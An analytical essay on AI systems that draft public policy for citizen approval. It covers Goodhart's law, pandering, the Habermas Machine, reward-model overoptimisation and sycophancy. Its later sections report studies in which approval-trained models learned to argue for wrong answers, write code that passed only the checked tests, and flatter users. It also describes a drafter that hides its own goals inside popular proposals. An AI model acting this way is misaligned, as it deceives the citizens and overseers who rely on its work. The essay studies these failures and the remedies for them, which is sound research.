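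An independent office would need access to the drafter's data and cost estimates, or it could do little more than repeat them. It would also need protection from political pressure (California's attorney general is an elected politician). Many people would not read its work. Of the trial participants who said they had received the state guide, only 54 percent usually or always read it. A chatbot restricted to the office's material might reach more people, and auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions to check for slanted answers.

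Warnings are a cheaper remedy than an independent office. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also helps. But if a warning makes citizens discount everything the drafter tells them, they will also discount a true account of failing bridges. Neither remedy would give citizens an alternative to vote for.

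## Why optimising for approval can part from the public good

A drafter whose only goal is to please citizens can still serve them badly. A city might build one because it distrusts drafters with goals of their own, and such a drafter would have no department to favour and no pet project to get past the voters.

In the example with 101 citizens and a default of 20, the drafter pursuing its own goal proposes 80 and wins by one vote, while the one maximising approval proposes 21 and wins 80 votes. Auditors looking for a hidden agenda might catch the drafter that proposes 80, but they would find nothing wrong with the one that proposes 21, because it does what its designers asked.

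### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a looser form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that drafts policies to win approval relies on the pattern that the policies citizens approve of tend to be good for them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways such a pattern can fail.

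Picking the draft with the highest approval also picks for luck, which is one form of Goodhart's law, called regressional. The most popular of 500 transport plans is probably a good plan, but it may also have a catchy name, or pollsters may have asked about it in a week of bad traffic.

In the extremal variant, a drafter pushes approval beyond the range where it tracked citizens' interests. Modest fare cuts may be both popular and good for a city, but a drafter searching for the most popular fare may choose zero, leaving too little money to run the buses.

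In the causal variant, the drafter raises approval without advancing the goal. Punctual buses make residents better off and also make them approve of the transport budget. If the drafter instead sends every household a small rebate the week before the vote, approval rises but the buses run no better. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires someone with a different goal. For example, a property developer who knows that the drafter favours popular plans could offer to provide a free playground under any plan that also rezones the developer's land. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The name comes from a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

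A drafter with its own goal is an adversary in this sense, because citizens select policies by approval and the drafter attaches its goal to whatever they will approve. The other three variants can mislead a drafter that maximises approval even if nobody means harm.

### Picking the most popular draft

Suppose that a draft's approval score, A, is its true value to citizens, V, plus an error, E. Value and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, so a score of zero means a typical draft. The best estimate of a draft's true value is then

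expected V = A × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If value and error both have a variance of 1, a draft that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the error's variance is 4, the draft's expected true value is only 0.6.

This need not lead to a bad choice. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that if regressional error is the only problem, the draft with the highest score is still the best bet, though it will probably fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for this shortfall with Bayes' rule, as the formula above does. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional error isn't really an example of Goodhart's law, because the measure remains linked to the goal.

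The draft with the highest approval score has the highest expected value only if approval is equally reliable for every draft. Suppose a bridge repair plan scores 2 and a pension reform scores 3, and that citizens judge bridges more accurately than pensions, with error variances of 1 and 4. An approval-maximising drafter chooses the pension reform, even though its expected value is 0.6 and the repair plan's is 1.0.

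Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose value and error again each have a variance of 1, but one draft in a thousand contains a gimmick that raises the error's variance to 100. Drafts that score 3 still have an average true value of 1.5, and those that score 5 average about 2.4. But the average falls to 1.6 at a score of 6 and to 0.1 at a score of 8, where nearly every draft contains a gimmick. Choosing more popular drafts therefore gets citizens better policy only up to a point, after which it gets them worse policy.

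*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* draws the general lesson that optimising hard is safe when errors are light-tailed (very large errors almost never occur) but not when they are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether Goodhart's law takes a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, or a strong form, in which it does harm.

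A gimmick is also more likely to win when more drafts are compared. If about one draft budget in a thousand is a gimmick, a school board that compares a dozen will rarely see one, but the million drafts an AI scores will include about a thousand, and one of those will almost certainly get the top score.

### Dividing effort between appeal and substance

A drafter also has to decide how to divide its effort. Suppose it has 10 units of effort for each plan. A unit spent on appeal, such as a slogan or a giveaway, adds 2 approval points. A unit spent on substance, such as working out which bridges need repair, adds only 1, because citizens notice less of it.

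An approval-maximising drafter spends all 10 units on appeal. An own-goal drafter that needs 6 points to pass spends 3 units on appeal and the other 7 on its own aim. Neither does any work on substance. (A public-interest drafter could spend all 10 units on substance and still pass.)

Now suppose that citizens become much better at recognising substance, so that it earns 3 points a unit.

| Drafter | Points per unit of substance | Appeal | Substance | Own aim | Approval |
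|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-maximising | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Own-goal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Approval-maximising | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Own-goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

When citizens judge plans better, the approval-maximising drafter puts all its effort into substance. The own-goal drafter adds a little substance, but it also has more effort left for its own aim because winning approval takes less. Raising the approval bar instead constrains the own-goal drafter and leaves the approval-maximising drafter unchanged. If a plan needs 12 points and each unit of substance earns 1, the own-goal drafter has to spend 6 units on appeal, leaving 4 for its own aim. Citizens still get no substance from either drafter, and a public-interest drafter would have to move 2 units from substance to appeal.

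The all-or-nothing result depends on each added unit of appeal winning more approval. If only the first 4 units did so, an approval-maximising drafter would put the other 6 into substance. Still, the example resembles a more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises it as showing that leaving some human preferences out of a system's goal can be catastrophic when the system makes the best possible use of its resources.

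### Officials who know better

Human officials face a similar temptation. In 1950, during a difficult re-election campaign, California's governor, Earl Warren, proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff. According to Snyder (2011), the political economist Kenneth Shotts concluded from Warren's later writings that Warren knew the oath would probably not work. Shotts calls this pandering, which means choosing a policy that voters think is best for them while knowing that another is better.

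Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts developed a theory of pandering in 2001, and *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2022) sets out their model in full. In their model, voters think that policy A is probably right. Skilled officials always know whether it is, while less skilled officials have good but imperfect evidence. Suppose A is right 60 percent of the time and the less skilled officials' evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If everyone followed their evidence, skilled officials would choose A 60 percent of the time and less skilled officials 54 percent, so choosing A is a slight sign of skill. A less skilled official whose evidence favours policy B would be 61 percent sure that B is right, but might still choose A to look competent.

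In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole study officials who all know which policy is right but don't all want what citizens want. There are two decisions, with an election in between. Suppose that 80 percent of officials share citizens' aims and the popular option is right 60 percent of the time. Their formulas then give these results.

| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two |
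|---|---|
| Citizens, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official who can't be voted out | 1.60 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters learn nothing before the election | 1.40 |
| An elected official who cares more about policy than office, if voters learn nothing before the election | 1.63 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters are likely to learn the results in time | 1.80 |

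An official who mainly wants to stay in office always picks the popular option if voters won't learn how it turned out. That decision is then no better than a referendum, and voters learn nothing about the official from it. When officials care more about policy, their choices reveal something about their aims, so voters can replace some of the officials who don't share the public's aims.

Accountability is most useful when voters are likely to learn a policy's results before they vote again. Even officials with other aims then choose the right policy, because they want to please voters who will be better informed by the next election. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering". If an official values staying in office twice as much as getting their way now, the chance that voters find out must be more than one half for the official to choose the right policy.

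Maskin and Tirole also find that elected officials have less reason than judges to pay for research into which policy is right, and more reason to pay for opinion polls. An approval-maximising drafter would likewise put more effort into studying residents' opinions than into studying the bridges.

American presidents seem to pander selectively. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 and, according to Newswise, found that presidents with unusually high or low approval ratings were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A popular president can risk losing some support, but an approval-maximising drafter has an incentive to avoid any loss, however high its approval already is.

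Not every model predicts pandering. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections*, find that two rival candidates may overreact to their private information, and that voters would gain if both pandered somewhat. A drafter with a proposal monopoly has no rival to outdo by overreacting.

A veto also differs from an election because citizens judge the proposal rather than the official. Pandering can still arise under a veto, as *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows with an adviser who must win approval for one of two projects. Suppose a city tram is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 to citizens, and bus lanes are equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the drafter knows the true values. It ranks the two plans as citizens would, but it gets nothing from the default, which is worth 5.2 to citizens.

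If the drafter always recommended the better plan, citizens would accept the tram, because they would know it was worth 7. They would reject bus lanes, because recommended bus lanes would be worth only 5 on average. The drafter therefore has a reason to recommend the tram even when it is worth 1 and bus lanes are worth 4. In equilibrium it does so in a third of those cases, and citizens accept every tram plan but only a quarter of the bus plans. They get 5.75 on average, compared with 6.1 if the drafter were always honest. So a drafter can pander simply because it wants a plan to pass.

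### Where approval is least reliable

Delayed costs are easy to hide from voters. A drafter can pay for lower fares by putting off bridge repairs, and voters won't face the cost until long after the vote. A study by Healy and Malhotra suggested that voters are short-sighted. They rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster prevention, though a dollar of prevention saved about 15 dollars in damage.

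Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their surveys, 69 percent of Americans preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). Most people wanted more prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and ballot measures to fund it were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward prevention partly because they seldom hear about it.

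People discount delayed benefits to some extent. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) reports a British experiment with 2,405 people, in which the oldest group was 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 50 years than one that paid off within 10. But the number of lives a policy would save mattered more than the delay. *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) attributes much of the discounting to uncertainty about the long term. Citizens may well approve a bridge repair plan if the drafter proposes one, so the greater danger is that it proposes a cheap budget that doesn't mention the bridges.

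Costs spread across many people are also hard to notice. A new sports hall pleases its neighbours, while everyone else pays a few euros a year for it. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole model an official who spends on particular groups to show that she shares their concerns. This widens the deficit when voters can't see how the spending affects it. If they can see the deficit but don't know how free-spending the official is, she may instead spend less to look prudent.

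Most citizens have no opinion on technical clauses, such as whether to use a tax credit or a deduction. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, the popular option is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A drafter that seeks only approval has no reason to get such a clause right unless citizens would notice a mistake before the vote.

Some policies mostly affect people who can't vote on them, including children, future residents and commuters from the next town. Better information won't necessarily help them, because a fully informed electorate could still ignore them. Minorities can vote but may be outvoted every time. Maskin and Tirole find that unaccountable judges do better than either referendums or elected officials when a policy is likely enough to hurt a minority far more than it helps the majority.

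### Whether the public good is anything more than approval

Citizens can approve a budget even when most of them would prefer a different one. The approval-maximising drafter's proposal of 21 passes easily, yet 65 of the 101 citizens would rather have 50. This objection to the proposal rests on citizens' own preferences, so it does not depend on anyone else's judgement of what is good for them.

Citizens can also disagree with their own earlier judgement. Maskin and Tirole define the right policy as the one voters would favour if they knew enough to rank the options, so this standard still comes from the voters. If someone approves a budget of 90 because they think the bridges are failing, and then learns that the bridges are sound, they find out that the budget didn't serve their own wishes.

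This answer works best for disagreements about facts. If citizens differ over whether quiet streets matter more than fast ones, information may never settle the question, and a vote may be the fairest way to decide. The answer also leaves out non-voters, whose claims rest on a moral view that the sceptic may not share.

### Informed approval and approval years later

A city could try to measure informed approval before the vote. In a deliberative poll, for example, a sample of residents studies and discusses a question before giving an opinion. This would help most with technical clauses and hidden costs. But someone has to choose what the residents read, and a drafter that supplied the material could slant it. They also can't know how the policy will turn out.

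Approval measured five years later reflects the policy's results. If hindsight cut the error's variance from 1 to 0.25, a score of 3 would imply a true value of 2.4 instead of 1.5. Scoring drafts by this later approval would encourage the forward-looking pandering that Maskin and Tirole describe. A drafter trying to please future citizens would have a reason to repair the bridges.

But residents can also misjudge a budget in hindsight. They may blame it for a recession, or see no benefit in flood defences if no flood comes. Gilens and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be more short-sighted about the past than about the future. Five years is also too soon to judge a bridge, and by then the city may have replaced the model that designed it. In the meantime, the drafter could try to improve residents' opinions of the budget instead of improving the budget.

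Uneven scrutiny is another problem. Snyder describes a model by Ashworth and Shotts in which voters keep an official who made a popular choice unless it proves wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if it proves right. If the truth seldom comes out, the popular choice is safer. Devdariani and Hirsch find that making information easier to get can increase pandering, because voters usually look harder at unpopular policies, so officials may avoid them to escape scrutiny. Later polls would have the same bias if residents mainly reviewed the drafter's controversial budgets. Residents also couldn't rate good plans that the drafter never proposed.

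Later scores would do less to restrain a drafter that has its own goal. They would influence it only if a bad score could end its monopoly on proposals or remove some other means of pursuing that goal. If the drafter could fully achieve its goal through a single irreversible decision, such as selling the bus depot, residents' opinions five years later would give it little reason to act differently.

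*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing with one measure and checking the result with another whose errors are independent of the first's. A city could let the drafter seek approval at the vote and have an independent board review a random sample of policies years later, including their effects on non-voters. If the city then rewarded the drafter for the board's scores, the drafter would have a reason to learn what impresses the board and optimise for that too. Maskin and Tirole suggest that such evaluators should not answer to voters, because evaluators who do might also pander.

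## What AI systems trained on approval have done

The closest existing system to an approval-maximising drafter is the Habermas Machine. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built it to write statements that a divided group would endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

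### How the Habermas Machine drafts

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model uses these paragraphs to write perhaps 32 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to produce a revised set of statements.

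According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, the simulated election contributes most to the statements' popularity. The model that predicts the rankings is small and old, but training on people's ratings let it outperform a much larger model that was given only instructions.

The voting rule matters too. The system uses the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat every other draft head to head, if there is one. If it correctly predicted the 101 citizens' preferences among budgets of 21, 50 and 80, it would choose 50, which a majority prefers to either of the others. The approval-maximising drafter proposed 21 because it compared each budget only with the default of 20. Comparing drafts with one another would avoid that mistake, but only if the candidates included a draft proposing 50, and a drafter with its own goal could leave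 that draft out. Tessler and colleagues prevented duplicate candidates but did nothing else to make them diverse.

### What its users thought

The machine did somewhat better than human mediators, who were not professionals. In each of 75 groups, one member received training and the promise of a generous bonus for writing statements that the others preferred to the machine's. The others chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more or less likely to include the minority's view.

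Members preferred the statements revised in response to their critiques over the originals 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check that people weren't just favouring whatever they saw last, Tessler and colleagues showed 245 people revisions that used their critiques alongside revisions that ignored them, and the groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher. Citizens with only a veto would have no way to ask for such revisions.

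The process also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions came no closer together. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that bias in the model caused such shifts, and opinions on Brexit did not change. Still, a shift of that size could make a losing proposal win, so a drafter that runs the discussion before a vote also has some power to persuade.

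### What the experiments left out

In the study by Tessler and colleagues, participants said how strongly they agreed with a statement, and nothing happened to them if it was wrong. The machine does not check facts, and the researchers accept that ill-informed opinions may lead it to produce an ill-informed statement. Their assembly also had no expert testimony. A group can endorse a statement in favour of free childcare without settling who will pay for it, but anyone drafting a budget has to decide that.

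The groups also did not make binding decisions or face a default outcome if they disagreed. The later essay describes the system as a way to prompt discussion, not as a source of binding policy. It also warns that seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and combining their statements in stages, so that people can check each stage.

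*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system named after him that optimises for consensus may work against his theory. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because fair and transparent procedures are necessary where people disagree deeply and have unequal power. They think language models would do more good in informal public debate.

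*Habermolt* (2026) describes a successor to the Habermas Machine that gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. The original system requires people to read, write and come back for another round, which limits how many will take part. Representatives save people time, but a model's guesses replace the human ratings and critiques that kept the original system responsive to its users.

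### Minorities and proportional representation

The Habermas Machine did not simply side with the majority. Members in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. (Members' own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.)

Ordinary language models may do worse when nobody can critique what they write. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinions. On a question about tariffs, people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' were less well represented in the summaries, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a more open question about AI, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. These figures are approximate because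 another model scored the summaries, and its ratings matched people's only moderately.

A small average gap can hide a serious omission. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could group these under a general category such as "community impact" and still represent nearly all the commenters accurately.

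In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues designed a process to guarantee minorities a place in a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. If the slate has five statements and everyone in any fifth of the population would rate the same statement at or above some level, at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate that highly. Fish and colleagues prove that the process achieves this if a language model can perfectly predict people's ratings and write the best statement for any group.

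Real models make errors, so the researchers also tested the method in practice. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and matched the statements to a new sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, later proved a weaker guarantee that allows for model errors. Their version also divides a fixed number of words between groups, so if nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the larger group gets nine-tenths of the text.

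For the 101 citizens, a slate of five might contain budgets of roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. These would represent public opinion much better than the single figure of 21. But the city can adopt only one budget, so somebody still has to choose among the five.

In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) propose that separate AI agents represent each group affected by a regulation. A published rule would combine the groups' preferences, and a human regulator would make the decision. In their example, a majority would vote to put all of a region's polluting power plants in one neighbourhood, because most people live elsewhere. A rule that gives more weight to those who would suffer most could prevent this. According to the paper, nobody has yet built such a system for regulation.

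### Reward models and too much optimisation

The part of the Habermas Machine that predicts rankings is a reward model, a model trained to predict human approval. To build one, developers usually show people pairs of answers and record which they prefer. The reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher and can then score new answers in place of people. Developers can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a language model to write answers that score well. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback and is a standard part of making a chatbot.

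A drafter built this way could go wrong if its reward model mispredicts what citizens will approve, or if citizens approve something that is bad for them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the first problem in models that are now old. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one that scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the formula

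gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from a typical answer, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). For illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2 give these results.

| Drafts compared | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

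A drafter with this reward model would do better choosing from 100 drafts than from a million. Gao and colleagues tested the formula with up to 60,000 answers, so the last row is an extrapolation. They point out that regressional error can't explain the fall if the errors follow a bell curve.

More ratings help, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40 percent. A developer with few comparisons should also optimise less, because optimising further may make the answers worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the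 reward model on new ratings slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

Referendums would give a policy-drafting AI very few comparisons to learn from. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and a city that held 20 referendums a year would need a century to supply that many, though newer models may need fewer. The AI would have to learn mainly from polls.

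The veto gives some protection against this first problem. If the drafter misjudges what citizens want and proposes something they can see is bad, citizens can reject it. The second problem is harder to guard against, because citizens would vote for the bad proposal.

### Wrong answers that people believed

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two small models, now old, and tasks with known right answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

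Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes.

| Task and source of ratings | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

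In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Without being told to mislead anyone, the trained model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and in the programming task it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

These results would be more serious in a referendum, because a majority vote can magnify a moderate loss of judgement. When the AI was trained on ratings for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. If each citizen judged independently and had the same chance of approving a flawed plan, a large electorate would reject nearly every flawed plan at 41 percent and pass nearly every one at 65 percent. Real voters share sources and make the same mistakes, and some flaws are easier to see than others, so the change would be less abrupt.

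### Flattery

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had rightly thought that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in early trials seemed to like it.

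Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and protects the user's self-image. The title challenges the common view that people's ratings cause the problem. If sycophancy arises earlier in training, a city could not prevent it just by keeping approval ratings away from its drafting AI.

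Sycophancy has persisted as models have become more capable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early research in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than other people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

Flattery also depends on the setting. *SyPS* (2026) finds that models flatter more when users seek validation or apply emotional pressure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the answers models give to the same 1,000 prompts in chatbot apps and through programming interfaces. Auditors who tested a drafter only through a programming interface could therefore misjudge how much it flatters citizens in an app.

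A law has the same text for everyone, but a chatbot that explains it can flatter each citizen separately. It might tell both cyclists and drivers that a transport plan puts their group first. Auditors could catch this by asking about the plan as a cyclist and then as a driver, much as some sycophancy tests present a model with both sides of a personal dispute.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

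Better-informed raters may not be enough. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from people who had judged answers without a time limit, yet it led to the 58.5 percent error rate. The test was imperfect because the model only imitated those careful raters and the final evaluators had just three minutes. Still, it suggests that a city should not rely on careful ratings during training if citizens will vote in a hurry.

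Judging a system by its results works only for the results that someone checks. In the programming task, the training reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest of its tests, which averaged about 34 per program, and the model learned to pass those two. A city that judged its drafter by bus punctuality and road repairs might similarly get improvements in both while its drains were neglected. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding a system for steps that an overseer expects to turn out well, instead of for the final result. It suggests that relying more on results would raise measured performance but also make it easier for the system to succeed by methods the overseer doesn't understand.

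The essay on the Habermas Machine cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. A city would need to get such critiques from a system that gained nothing from the drafter's success. AI is less useful as a replacement for human raters. When general-purpose models rated summaries of public opinion, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with people's scores.

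Attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. A simpler remedy is to tell the model not to flatter, which *SyPS* finds tends to help. But the people who configure an own-goal drafter may not want to give it that instruction.

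### From chat answers to laws

Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people were misled. Nobody knows on the day of the vote whether a transport plan is the right one, and even years later it may be unclear what would have happened under a different plan. If people approve wrong answers about a passage in front of them, they may well approve a wrong forecast of bridge repairs in 2040.

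Voters have weeks to judge a plan, while the evaluators had minutes, and opponents and journalists can look for faults on voters' behalf. But voters have less reason to be careful. Evaluators of the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, while voters earn nothing for studying a plan.

The greatest difference is how quickly people can correct a mistake. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery at once, and the company could restore the old model within days. A city that postpones bridge repairs may not see the damage for ten years, and by then its drafter may have learned from many more votes that postponing repairs is popular. Researchers could test this by having models draft budgets for a simulated city, asking people to vote on them, and running the simulation forward to compare each budget's popularity with the condition of the bridges.

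## What happens when citizens say no: choosing the default

When a city's citizens reject a budget, the default determines whether the buses run as they did last year, run less often or stop. The people who choose the default therefore make policy, and they also determine how much pressure the drafter can put on citizens to vote yes.

School budgets in two American states illustrate the difference. In New York, courts have interpreted the state constitution to require schools to stay open whatever voters decide, according to the State Education Department's *Budgeting Handbook*. Oregon had no such guarantee. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in September 1987 that schools there had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them.

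Even a modest default involves detailed choices. If New York voters don't approve free supplies, parents have to buy their children's pencils and crayons, though the state's guidance makes an exception for the oversized crayons that young children use.

Romer and Rosenthal explain that in Oregon, the amount a district could levy without a vote started from a figure tied to its 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. By 1971, this limit was about 25 times the original figure, but it was still zero for a district that had started from zero. School boards in two otherwise identical districts could therefore have very different power over voters because of what each district had spent 55 years earlier.

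### Why citizens may be safer if some spending needs no vote

Romer and Rosenthal's paradox is that requiring a vote on every euro can leave most voters worse off, even though it seems like the strictest possible control. If voters reject the proposal, both the tax and the service it funds fall to zero, which the drafter can use as a threat.

In the running example, a default of 0 lets the drafter pass its favourite budget, 90. With a default of 40, which the drafter could spend without a vote, it could pass at most 60, which 75 of the 101 citizens prefer to 90. One of those 75 is the citizen whose ideal point is 10. That citizen likes a default of 0 better than a default of 40, but the default of 0 leads to a budget of 90 instead of 60 because most other citizens will accept a very large budget to avoid having none.

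The allowance helps only up to a point, because a drafter allowed to spend 70 would do so and never hold a vote.

Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a 1976 bill in Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, with their budgets justified from zero. Supporters of these "sunset" and "zero-base" rules wanted to eliminate outdated programmes. Critics mostly objected that the reviews would be an enormous task and that defence and the courts should not lapse in the meantime.

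Romer and Rosenthal also speculated, going beyond their formal model, that the rules might make agencies more powerful. A congressional committee swamped with reviews, or distracted by a crisis, might stop examining budgets closely. An agency that controlled the proposals could then ask for more money, knowing that a majority would not let its programme disappear. The argument applies only to programmes that most people want to keep, and expiry could still end the others.

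An AI that writes every policy could gain more from expiry than a single agency would. If all of a city's rules lapsed in the same year, citizens might have to approve whatever replacement the AI offered or go without basic rules such as a building code. Staggering the expiry dates would reduce that pressure, as would reverting to an older rule instead of having none.

### Oregon's safety net

In 1977, Oregon voters rejected an amendment that would have ended most of the threat of school closures. The vote was 69 percent to 31, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*. The amendment would have let a school board levy the previous year's amount, plus a limited increase, after voters had rejected its proposed levy twice. Ten years later, voters approved a "safety net" by 223,417 votes to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon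 1987 ballot measures*. Under the Oregon Constitution's *Section 11a*, a district could levy as much for operating costs as it had the year before, whether or not voters approved a new budget.

Corcoran and colleagues used this change to test the setter model. Before 1987, the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, with no adjustment for inflation. They found that the safety net "sharply limited" boards' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

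This finding strengthens the earlier evidence from Oregon, which compared districts that might have differed in other ways. Here the state changed the default for existing districts, and the boards' power changed with it. The 15 percent gap in the earlier research gives a rough estimate of how much the threat of closure raised budgets. But the safety net may have cut budgets by less than that, because it also protected whatever voters had approved under that threat.

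The safety net kept schools open but did not keep them well funded. By September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 districts were relying on it, and critics called it a "safety noose". Hillsboro cut 50 teachers after voters rejected a $2.5 million levy. By May 1989, 48 districts had fallen back on the safety net, according to *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989). The Josephine County district had $800,000 less revenue than two years before. It had laid off 65 employees, had no art, music or physical education teachers, and had temporarily stopped all its school buses.

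### New York's contingency budgets

New York also limits what happens after a no vote, but its rule covers a district's spending as well as the tax it can raise. If voters reject a budget, the board may try once more or adopt a contingency budget, which it must do after a second defeat. The statute bars the district from raising more in tax than it did the year before (New York State Senate, *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget*, 2019). A contingency budget also can't pay for new equipment, nonessential maintenance or most building work (The Post-Journal, *Randolph Voters Defeat Budget In Revote*, 2026).

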